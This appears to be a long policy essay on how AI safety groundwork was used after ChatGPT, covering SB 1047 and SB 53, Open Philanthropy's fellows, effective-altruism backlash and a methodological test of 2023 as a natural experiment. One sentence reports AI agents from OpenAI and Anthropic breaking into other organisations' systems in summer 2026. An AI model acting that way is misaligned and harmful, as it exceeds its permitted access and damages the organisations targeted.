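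The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group founded in Washington in 2023, wrote a model bill, and staff often asked which department should run its proposed office. To answer, the group had to study how the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. It learned that NIST did not want to enforce safety rules, and chose a new office elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Researchers could have learned all this in 2021, because none of it depended on ChatGPT.

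Other ideas stalled at the same point. Researchers had suggested, for example, that the US government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards. The promise could have been a short letter, but apparently nobody drafted one for an official to sign.

More drafting would also have had drawbacks, because many policy ideas that look good in outline turn out to be useless or harmful. Open Philanthropy had hesitated over policy goals before 2021 for that reason, and it is reasonable for only a few ideas to become bills. But the field could have tested a handful of its better ideas by drafting them as bills, which is an easy way to discover that an idea does not work.

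Legislators also needed a rule for openly released models. A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its servers, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Researchers had argued about open release since 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but they had not agreed on a rule.

President Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study AI models whose weights are publicly available. In July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being and recommended collecting more evidence. Technical solutions were no more advanced. Reuel and colleagues mention "self-destructing" models, which are meant to be hard to retrain for harmful purposes, but describe the idea as underexplored and not ready for use.

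Finally, a bill needs sponsors who will remain in office to push it. The field had helped place staff with both parties, but it seems to have had few senior Republican allies. In December 2024, a few weeks before Senator Mitt Romney retired, he and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department to oversee the most advanced AI, much as the Center for AI Policy had wanted.

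### SB 1047, a law drafted during the surge

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, tried to write the missing law in California. He published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, more than fourteen months after ChatGPT's release. The bill's sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, so the AI safety field was involved from the start.

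Before training a model above the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost, a developer would have to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

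Much of this resembled the company safety policies of 2023, but here the state's attorney general could sue a developer. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so the maximum was more than $10 million if that cost exceeded $100 million.

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly as objections came in. Developers of open models pointed out that they could not shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so he limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. He also specified that anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining someone else's model would become responsible for the result.

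The largest changes came in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. Wiener removed the proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it. It no longer let the attorney general seek fines for poor safety practices unless they had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

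OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate these risks, not individual states. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, feared it would harm open models and university research. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, which made it easier for a Democratic governor to veto it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it.

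Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it ignored smaller models, took no account of whether a model was used in a risky setting, and could give the public a false sense of security. He asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. Their work became the California report of June 2025, which favoured openness from companies, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

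Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around similar measures. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required, with a public version | Required and public |
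| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned |
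| Largest fine | 10% of the training compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept the parts that let outsiders see what a company is doing and dropped the parts that would have let a court decide whether the company was careful enough. A company can obey the law with a weak safety plan, as long as it publishes the plan, follows it and does not lie about it. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

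A draft from 2021 might not have saved SB 1047. It might have dealt with the shutdown of open models before the bill had opponents, and researchers might have found a better answer to the complaint about smaller models. But the companies also objected to legal responsibility for catastrophic harm, and earlier drafting would not have made that attractive to them.

SB 1047 made the second attempt, SB 53, easier. By 2025, California legislators had spent a year arguing about safety plans and whistleblowers, which is what Kingdon meant by softening. But SB 53 also required much less than SB 1047, and that alone could explain why it passed.

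### Why so little was ready

Several people on LessWrong blamed an old belief about how advanced AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described the usual picture as "a brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a small team makes a discovery, its program improves itself within weeks or hours, and the world changes before politicians have heard of it. People who expected this had little reason to write bills. In 2017 Yudkowsky also predicted that there would be no "fire alarm", meaning an event that made it socially acceptable to treat the danger as urgent, but ChatGPT came closer to being one than he had expected.

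This belief explains MIRI's priorities well, but it explains much less about the governance researchers, who studied chips, standards and company promises because they expected governments to matter. One participant in the discussion also doubted that believers in a sudden leap had been a majority in recent years.

A lack of people is a better explanation. The whole field had about 300 people in late 2022, so most good ideas had nobody to work on them. The former Oxford researcher who described those shortages on LessWrong also recalled that an attempt to develop and test clear public messages about extreme risks failed because nobody had time for it.

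But the field's size does not explain why two thirds of its people did technical work. Another participant objected that computer scientists with no talent for public speaking would not have produced a good media strategy, which is true, but the field could have hired other people. Someone who had started a book on AI safety for general readers in June 2022 suggested that a donor should have spent up to $1 million, several years earlier, on five to ten accessible books about AI and biological risks. One million dollars would have been about 2% of what the field spent in 2020.

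Part of the reason was that many people on LessWrong distrusted campaigning, which they thought encouraged bad reasoning. The 2022 competition for short arguments about AI risk was controversial there because it looked too political. Some also feared that action would backfire. They pointed to OpenAI, which sped up the AI race even though its founders had talked about safety.

Others argued that a strategy written before ChatGPT might have needed rewriting every couple of years, because nobody could yet know which arguments the public would find convincing or which policies would make sense. This is a good reason not to settle technical details early. A bill written around GPT-3 in 2020 might have set its threshold in parameters instead of computing power, and even the 10²⁶ threshold was becoming outdated within a few years.

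Uncertainty about how AI will develop is a poor reason to put off drafting the parts of a bill that hardly depend on it, such as protection for whistleblowers, a duty to report accidents, and the choice of a department to receive the reports. Most of what California kept in SB 53 fits this description, and someone could have drafted it in 2019.

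## What earlier ties cost: funding, reputation and political backlash

By autumn 2023 the AI safety field had few bills ready for Congress, but it had trained people in Senate offices and federal agencies, and one foundation had funded many of them. Officials valued the help, but critics objected to its source, and especially to its connection with effective altruism.

Effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, developed around 2010 among people concerned with global poverty. Many members later concluded that preventing catastrophes from advanced AI was one of the best causes to support.

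Its most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in the month ChatGPT came out. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. FTX money had reached several organisations that became important in 2023. ARC said it would return a grant of $1.25 million, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators investigated $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic.

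The collapse of FTX was a serious loss for a small field, but Open Philanthropy kept funding it, and the lost money is not known to have stopped any of the work that governments later used. The collapse probably did more harm by leaving the field dependent on a single large donor and by linking it to a convicted fraudster, Sam Bankman-Fried. His name has come up in attacks on the field ever since, including in a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026.

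### Politico's report on the fellows

On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded. Bordelon set out two complaints. One was that donors with a stake in AI companies were paying people who helped write the rules for those companies. The other was that talk of extinction distracted Congress from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

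Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, its main funder, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, one of the foundation's senior staff, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funders had policy interests.

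Open Philanthropy replied that its OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his own investment into philanthropy. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices.

Bordelon had found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that complicates Zwetsloot's answer. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but would also value ideological diversity and expect no particular worldview. The biographies of the first 15 fellows, few of whom came from AI safety, fit Zwetsloot's account better than his critics'. But Stretton's objection doesn't depend on how Horizon chose fellows,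 because a fellow with no views on extinction could still hesitate to offend the foundation that pays their salary.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would pay attention to AI only once and use that chance to address speculative dangers. By the end of 2024, Congress had passed no major law on speculative or present dangers. President Biden's executive order, signed 17 days after the article, covered weapons and loss of control but also civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, so the fellows' supposed agenda had not displaced those other concerns at the White House.

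The report led to more coverage. Four days later, in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". She also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 24 times the cost of the first class of fellows. There is no sign that Horizon lost a placement or a grant because of the coverage, and it later placed fellows with both parties.

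### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who removed him had ties to the AI safety field. Helen Toner worked at CSET and, before that, at Open Philanthropy. Tasha McCauley worked part-time at RAND. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later described her as an advocate of effective altruism.

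Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed effective altruism, which he called the directors' religion. Many people in Silicon Valley came to think a few believers had nearly destroyed the leading AI company over a speculative fear.

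The evidence for that account is poor. The other two directors who voted to remove Altman were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who stayed on the new board. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days between Altman's removal and return, wrote that the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman for reasons other than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board, which learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors' views on AI risk may have made them less willing to tolerate this, but that is a weaker claim than Khosla's.

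The field still lost two sympathetic directors with the legal power to dismiss the head of the leading AI company. No think-tank post or fellowship offered comparable power. Governments seem to have continued their work on AI regardless. EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for companies like OpenAI three weeks after the dismissal, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

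### Two disputes at NIST

Six members of the House Science Committee, including its Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST on 14 December 2023 to complain about its plans for research grants connected with the new US AI Safety Institute. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST had told the committee's staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The plans did not come up at a public session two weeks later or at a briefing for congressional staff in December.

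The six members did not name the groups, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. The members wrote that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". One of their examples was a RAND report on AI and biological weapons that had not gone through academic peer review.

This complaint was better than most because NIST could fix the problem. A spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had not made a decision. If the committee's account of the November briefing is right, the members may have got NIST to change its procedure within six weeks. Their doubts about RAND's evidence were fair, since the report was preliminary. In January 2024 RAND published a fuller study, which found no statistically significant difference between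 biological attack plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone. RAND's decision to publish that result suggests it was not trying to spread alarm.

Three months after the letter, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST employees had threatened to resign if Paul Christiano joined the institute. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity, and resented a rushed hiring process. The article relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST.

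Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the weapons work the executive order required. He also sympathised with the scientists, saying NIST was used to careful measurement and was now supposed to test for hypothetical risks. In April the Commerce Department appointed Christiano despite the objections (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*), and no wave of resignations followed.

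### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Critics of the field often accuse it of helping AI companies with regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. In October 2023 the main example was a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley to require companies to get a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with such a system, so it would entrench existing monopolies. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but not start-ups.

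Whether Raji or Levine is right depends on which models the rule covers. If complying cost $2 million a year, it would take a tenth of the budget of a company that spends $20 million a year, but only a thousandth of the budget of one that spends $2 billion. A licence that everyone needs would therefore favour the large company, as Raji feared. If the rule covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, the small company would pay nothing, as Levine argued, until it tried to catch up. Congress never passed a licensing law, so neither prediction has been tested.

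The companies' behaviour only partly fits the charge that safety rules serve their interests. Altman asked Congress for a licensing system, but Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed the idea in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI, Google and Meta later fought California's SB 1047. They would have had little reason to do so if strict safety rules mainly benefited them, although a large company can consistently want mild federal rules and oppose strict state ones.

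Cruz took up the charge in a September 2024 letter to RAND. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies, which was wrong, since Moskovitz and his wife provided most of its money. He also called Jason Matheny a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but according to Anthropic, Matheny had left nine months earlier, in December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He had joined the trust that September, and RAND at first defended him as a "financially disinterested trustee".

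In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner. Both men first tried to answer the charge with assurances and later cut the tie.

### The backlash after the 2024 election

"I'm not here to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told governments at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit series had begun at Bletchley as the AI Safety Summit, but France had renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vance also took up the charge of regulatory capture, telling his audience to ask whether large companies that wanted safety rules were trying to protect the public or themselves.

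Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she uses Vance's remark to illustrate how far government interest in AI safety had fallen. She gives several possible reasons for the decline, none of which involves effective altruism: new governments, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

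That month's setbacks in Washington also had other causes. Staff at the US AI Safety Institute expected to lose their jobs because, Fortune (2025) reported, most were new and still on probation. NIST's office for semiconductor subsidies faced the same threat. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that even modest bipartisan AI bills had stalled while members of Congress waited for signals from the White House and the administration cut science agencies.

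In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a plan, championed by Cruz, to discourage states from regulating AI. Many senators were concerned about children, musicians or states' rights rather than catastrophic risk. Still, the vote would have been closer if the attacks on effective altruism had made Republicans unwilling to support AI regulation.

The AI industry then began to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network of political committees called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes state AI laws that its backers consider burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. The backers of Leading the Future had commercial reasons to oppose regulation and would probably have spent the money regardless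 of who had funded AI safety research.

The administration increasingly focused its attacks on Anthropic. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

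A few weeks later, Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job running the Commerce Department's testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted when it realised where he had worked. But the Commerce Department, Mitchell reported, thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in another direction.

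Burns's is the best-documented case of someone losing a government post because of a tie to the AI safety world, but his tie was to a company in open conflict with the administration. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy's grants or effective altruism played any part in his removal. His successor, Chris Fall, left within three months. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had ousted both men, and complained that the centre had no permanent director while Chinese models were advancing fast.

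In June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline. The White House said the company had given an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" (*They screwed us*, 2026). R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a libertarian critic of AI regulation, as saying that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was about security, the Pentagon dispute, party politics or beliefs about AI.

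### Renewed interest and a hostile memo

Whittlestone had advised the field to prepare for an incident that would make governments focus on AI safety again. Several such incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Dario Amodei in calling for slower development.

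Hallas (2026) wrote in September, in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, that Trump had largely dismissed concerns about AI as fearmongering, which put him at odds with industry leaders and Congress. That month one of Trump's political advisers wrote the memo that brought up Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the adviser, who did not work for the White House, accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's work on animal welfare. The adviser also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network.

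The Amodeis deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology". The denial is easy to mock because she is married to Karnofsky and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, but these ties do not prove that the company's leaders share all of the movement's beliefs. Anthropic also had reason to keep its distance. Some months earlier, when its staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird", one of them told Axios.

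Yet the administration was testing advanced models while its allies attacked people who worried about them. Under Trump's June 2026 order, companies can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Altman called the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government has kept its standards confidential, and that neither side has to publish the results or reveal that a test took place.

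By November the testing centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House had also recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside the AI safety field and its critics used the word "superintelligence". It is now in the name of a government body under an administration whose allies ridicule the people who popularised it.

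Ordinary voters may have paid little attention to any of this. In polling that CBS News described in September, most Americans expected AI to take jobs, and nearly two thirds doubted that government policy would ensure its appropriate use. The questions were about AI in general, so the answers don't show what people think of effective altruism, but they give politicians who want stricter rules little reason to fear voters.

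### Whether the field could have avoided the costs

Less visible funding would probably have drawn more criticism, because secrecy was already one of the main complaints. Venkatasubramanian objected that Open Philanthropy's influence was "all kind of hidden". Jeff Alstott of RAND had asked people to keep his licensing proposal off the public internet, and the press reported the request. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but five months later the Washington Examiner was still using released government records to trace its links to Biden's advisers.

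More openness would have taken little effort. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could have printed its funders' names beside every fellow's, and Open Philanthropy could have told Politico how much it had spent on the programme, which it declined to do. NIST could have announced a competition before choosing anyone. These steps would have addressed the objections from Skaggs and the House committee, which were about how people had behaved, but not those in the 2026 memo, which were about what effective altruists believe.

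Having several large donors might also have helped, because critics could not have traced so much of the field to one billionaire. The field did gain a second large donor, FTX, in 2022, but FTX collapsed that November.

Broader alliances look more promising. Raji called the network "so homogenous" in its ideology, and in September 2023 civil-rights groups held their own briefing in Congress on the harm AI was already doing. In Brussels, by contrast, the Future of Life Institute had signed a joint letter with digital-rights organisations before ChatGPT came out, and the final AI Act included rules on both copyright and catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because the EU was already negotiating a bill and Congress was not. Allies also expect help with their own causes, and a field of a few hundred people had little time to give it.

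Whittlestone suggests looking for policies that also serve other goals, such as preparing for cyberattacks on infrastructure or helping governments monitor what AI can do. She says these benefits must be real, because she considers integrity vital in policy advocacy. The American testing centre has survived largely as a body for national security and industry. That approach would not have saved Burns's job, though, because the White House objected to his former employer.

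## Comparing the cases: does 2023 count as a natural experiment?

Governments or AI companies used all eight kinds of groundwork after ChatGPT came out, but some kinds got much further than others.

| Groundwork | Kind | State in November 2022 | Official process already waiting? | Grade of uptake | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST risk framework | Guidance | Second full draft published | Yes, under a 2020 act of Congress | Still in force | Version 1.0 in use, under revision |
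| Dangerous-capability tests | Method | In trial use, no standard procedure | No | Still in force | British institute tests leading models; American tests are voluntary |
| Company safety thresholds | Idea for a promise | An outline in a hiring notice | No | Still in force, but weaker | Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause |
| Trend data and expert surveys | Data | Published | No | Cited | Both continue; Britain also collects its own data |
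| Computing-power thresholds | Measure | Measure well developed, no limit chosen | Only in the EU | Still in force | Limits in EU and Californian law |
| EU general-purpose AI clause | Draft law | Approved by member states' ambassadors | Yes, a bill from 2021 | Still in force as an idea | Commission can fine developers |
| Academic networks | Contacts | Well established | No | Cited | Members still sign joint statements |
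| Trained people | Skills | A few in government, more at think tanks | Jobs existed, but no testing institute | Built in | British institute continues; most senior Biden staff have left government |

People have no text to grade, so the grade for trained people reflects the tests and drafts they worked on.

### What the eight have in common

NIST and the Council of the EU would have finished their texts without ChatGPT. In the other six cases, hardly anyone in government was looking for the work until the surge. None of the eight cases is good evidence that a government would have done nothing without the groundwork. The groundwork more plausibly changed what governments decided, or how quickly they decided it.

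Finished work was not always used more than unfinished work. The trend data and the academic networks were among the most mature groundwork in November 2022, but reached only the lowest grade. Company safety thresholds then existed only in outline, yet several companies later wrote them into their policies. One possible reason is that a threshold includes an instruction, while a growth rate or a list of signatures does not.

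Going through an official process seems to have helped safety work last. NIST's framework and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both have legislative backing, and both have survived governments that wanted less regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, could adopt or weaken its thresholds without anyone else's agreement.

The grades also depend on how broadly one defines the groundwork. For company thresholds, computing-power thresholds and the EU clause, only a general idea from before ChatGPT is still in force, and the detailed rules and numbers came later. If only specific texts and procedures counted, those three would lose the top grade, and only NIST's framework and the capability tests would keep it.

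Eight cases are too few to show which features mattered. Four yes-or-no features, such as whether the work was finished and whether an official process was already in place, can combine in sixteen ways, twice the number of cases. The cases also overlap, so they provide less evidence than eight unconnected cases would. Paul Christiano was involved in the tests, the company thresholds, the networks and the movement of people into government, and Open Philanthropy funded work in several of the eight cases.

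### What a natural experiment requires

In some American states, senators draw lots after each redrawing of the electoral map. Texas senators once drew slips of paper to decide who would serve two years and who would serve four. The political scientist Rocío Titiunik used such draws to study how term length affects legislators' behaviour. The lottery gave her two groups that differed only by chance, though she had not arranged it.

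In *Natural Experiments*, Titiunik (2020) found that researchers use the term "natural experiment" in several ways. Some reserve it for a real lottery that someone other than the researcher ran. Many accept a situation without a lottery if the researcher can credibly claim that events assigned the cases "as if" at random. Others use it for almost any comparison between a group that received something and a group that did not.

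Titiunik's own definition of a natural experiment has three conditions. The researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment of cases to groups, does not know the exact probabilities of assignment, and can point to an external factor that gave every case some chance of ending up in either group.

She adds that chance alone does not make two groups comparable. Suppose an official blows a fan at a pile of application forms and accepts those that fall on the floor. Nobody can predict the result, but if the pile is in alphabetical order, the forms at the top are more likely to blow away. Surnames often correlate with ethnicity, so the accepted and rejected applicants may have differed before the selection.

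Let Y(1) be how far a policy proposal gets if someone has prepared it in advance, and Y(0) how far it gets if nobody has. The effect of preparation is Y(1) − Y(0), but for any proposal only one of the two happens. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing prepared proposals with unprepared ones, but only if the chance of being prepared is unrelated to Y(1) and Y(0), or if they can correct for the relationship.

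### Testing 2023

The date of ChatGPT's release comes closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI chose it, and most people in the AI safety field had no say in it. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of May 2022, France's clause would have been two weeks old. NIST would not yet have published its second draft, Beth Barnes would not have advertised for testers, and the first Open Philanthropy technology fellows would not have started work. Whether these pieces were ready in time therefore depended partly on luck.

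ChatGPT had only one release date, and the surge of attention that followed reached every policy topic, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. A before-and-after comparison can show what the surge did to AI policy, but it cannot separate the effect of preparation from that of the surge.

Some topics had received more preparation than others, but not at random. People prepare what they expect someone to want, as the Berkeley researchers did for NIST and Dan Hendrycks did for the public.

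As a hypothetical example, suppose ten topics are popular with officials and ten are unpopular. Officials act on 80% of the popular topics and 20% of the unpopular ones, whether or not anyone has prepared a proposal. Researchers guess fairly well which topics are popular, and prepare proposals for eight popular topics and two unpopular ones. On average, officials then act on 68% of the prepared topics, since (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.68, but on only 32% of the others. Preparation appears to have more than doubled the chance of success, although in this example it had no effect.

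In reality, the field did not guess so well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked for years on theory that no official could use, and Open Philanthropy did not know which policies to ask for. These poor guesses reduce the bias but do not remove it.

The EU clause shows the same problem in a real case. In the spring of 2022, the Council moved from exempting general-purpose systems to imposing duties on their makers, so the topic was gaining support before the surge began. Anyone who saw only the stronger rules of 2023 might miss this earlier trend and credit a combination of preparation and ChatGPT.

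The AI companies complicate the comparison further, because they caused the shock and had also laid some of the groundwork. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside testers for GPT-4 before the public saw ChatGPT, and alignment researchers had helped to invent the method used to train ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lists a contractor for OpenAI in its author notes. The release was an outside event for NIST and the Council of the EU, but not for OpenAI's own safety policy.

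In *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, Dunning also asks how relevant the studied event is to the question people care about. ChatGPT was a popular product that harmed few people at first, and it reached politicians who had hardly thought about the subject. A future surge of attention might follow a disaster, or begin among officials who already have firm opinions. So even if 2023 were a perfect experiment, it would leave some doubt about whether the same preparation would work again.

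2023 counts as a natural experiment only on the loosest definition, which is so weak that meeting it proves nothing. It fails the "as if random" test and Titiunik's, because no external factor determined which topics people prepared. It is better described as a group of case studies with an unusually clear starting date, which lets anyone check what existed before the surge and what people wrote afterwards.

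### The proposals nobody remembers

All eight cases are in the table because somebody used the work. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain.

Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this can mislead. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown rich often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had grown fast under governments that tightly controlled workers and unions. Many scholars concluded that controlling labour helped economies grow.

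Geddes scored a much larger group of developing countries on labour repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, more repression still went with faster growth, with an R² of 0.56 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). In the larger group the R² was only 0.07, and growth was very slightly lower where repression was higher. Slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, but studies seeking to explain success had left them out. Geddes cautioned that this simple test did not disprove the theory, since other factors might hide a real effect.

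The same could happen with groundwork. These numbers are invented:

| Group (invented numbers) | Acted on | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared proposals that people remember | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| All prepared proposals, including forgotten ones | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| Topics with no prepared proposal | 12 | 30 | 40% |

In this example, officials acted on 40% of the prepared proposals, including the forgotten ones, and on 40% of the topics that nobody had prepared, so preparation made no difference to whether they acted. Someone who counts only the remembered proposals would wrongly conclude that preparation always works.

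The real totals are unknown. No government or company put into effect the windfall clause, the international agency with inspection powers or the theory of self-trusting AI systems. Including these three failures, the count is eight uses in eleven cases, or 73%. If a citation does not count as success, it falls to six in eleven, or 55%. These three failures are well known, but there must be others that nobody wrote about. Projects that lost their funding when FTX collapsed may have left very little to find.

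It is also hard to say what counts as one proposal. "Use computing power to regulate AI" could count as one proposal, or as dozens if each paper's recommendations are counted separately. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article about selection bias in qualitative research, finds that scholars who argue about this bias often disagree over how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Counting every paper could produce a lower success rate than counting only broad topics, so a critic and a supporter of the AI safety field could each choose the method that favors their view.

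The best remedy would be to start from a list made before November 2022, such as the recommendations in a 2020 report, and look up what happened to each item. The researcher would then not be choosing cases by their outcome. This would take fairly little work, though the result would still depend on how well the list predicted what officials wanted.

### Tracing rules back to their sources

Documents can show where the parts of a rule came from. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) breaks a finished regulation into terms and requirements and looks for the origin of each. For example, the Chinese technology company Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a less alarming name for deepfakes and similar content, and the term ended up in the title of a national regulation.

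Sheehan also explains why China's rules on recommendation algorithms protect delivery workers. In 2020 a magazine article drawing on research by Chinese sociologists described how delivery apps endangered riders through the routes and delivery times they set. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year officials had added protections for delivery workers to a regulation that had begun as a way to control online news.

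This method has an advantage over asking what the AI safety field achieved, because it involves tracing every source of a rule and could show that the field supplied none of it. It produced the best evidence in NIST's case, but applying it to Biden's executive order would require RAND's unpublished drafts.

Tracing a phrase or idea can show who supplied it, but not what officials would have written without it, since another adviser might have suggested something similar a month later. Tracing also starts from existing rules, so it misses the proposals that officials rejected.

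### Prepared and unprepared topics in one government

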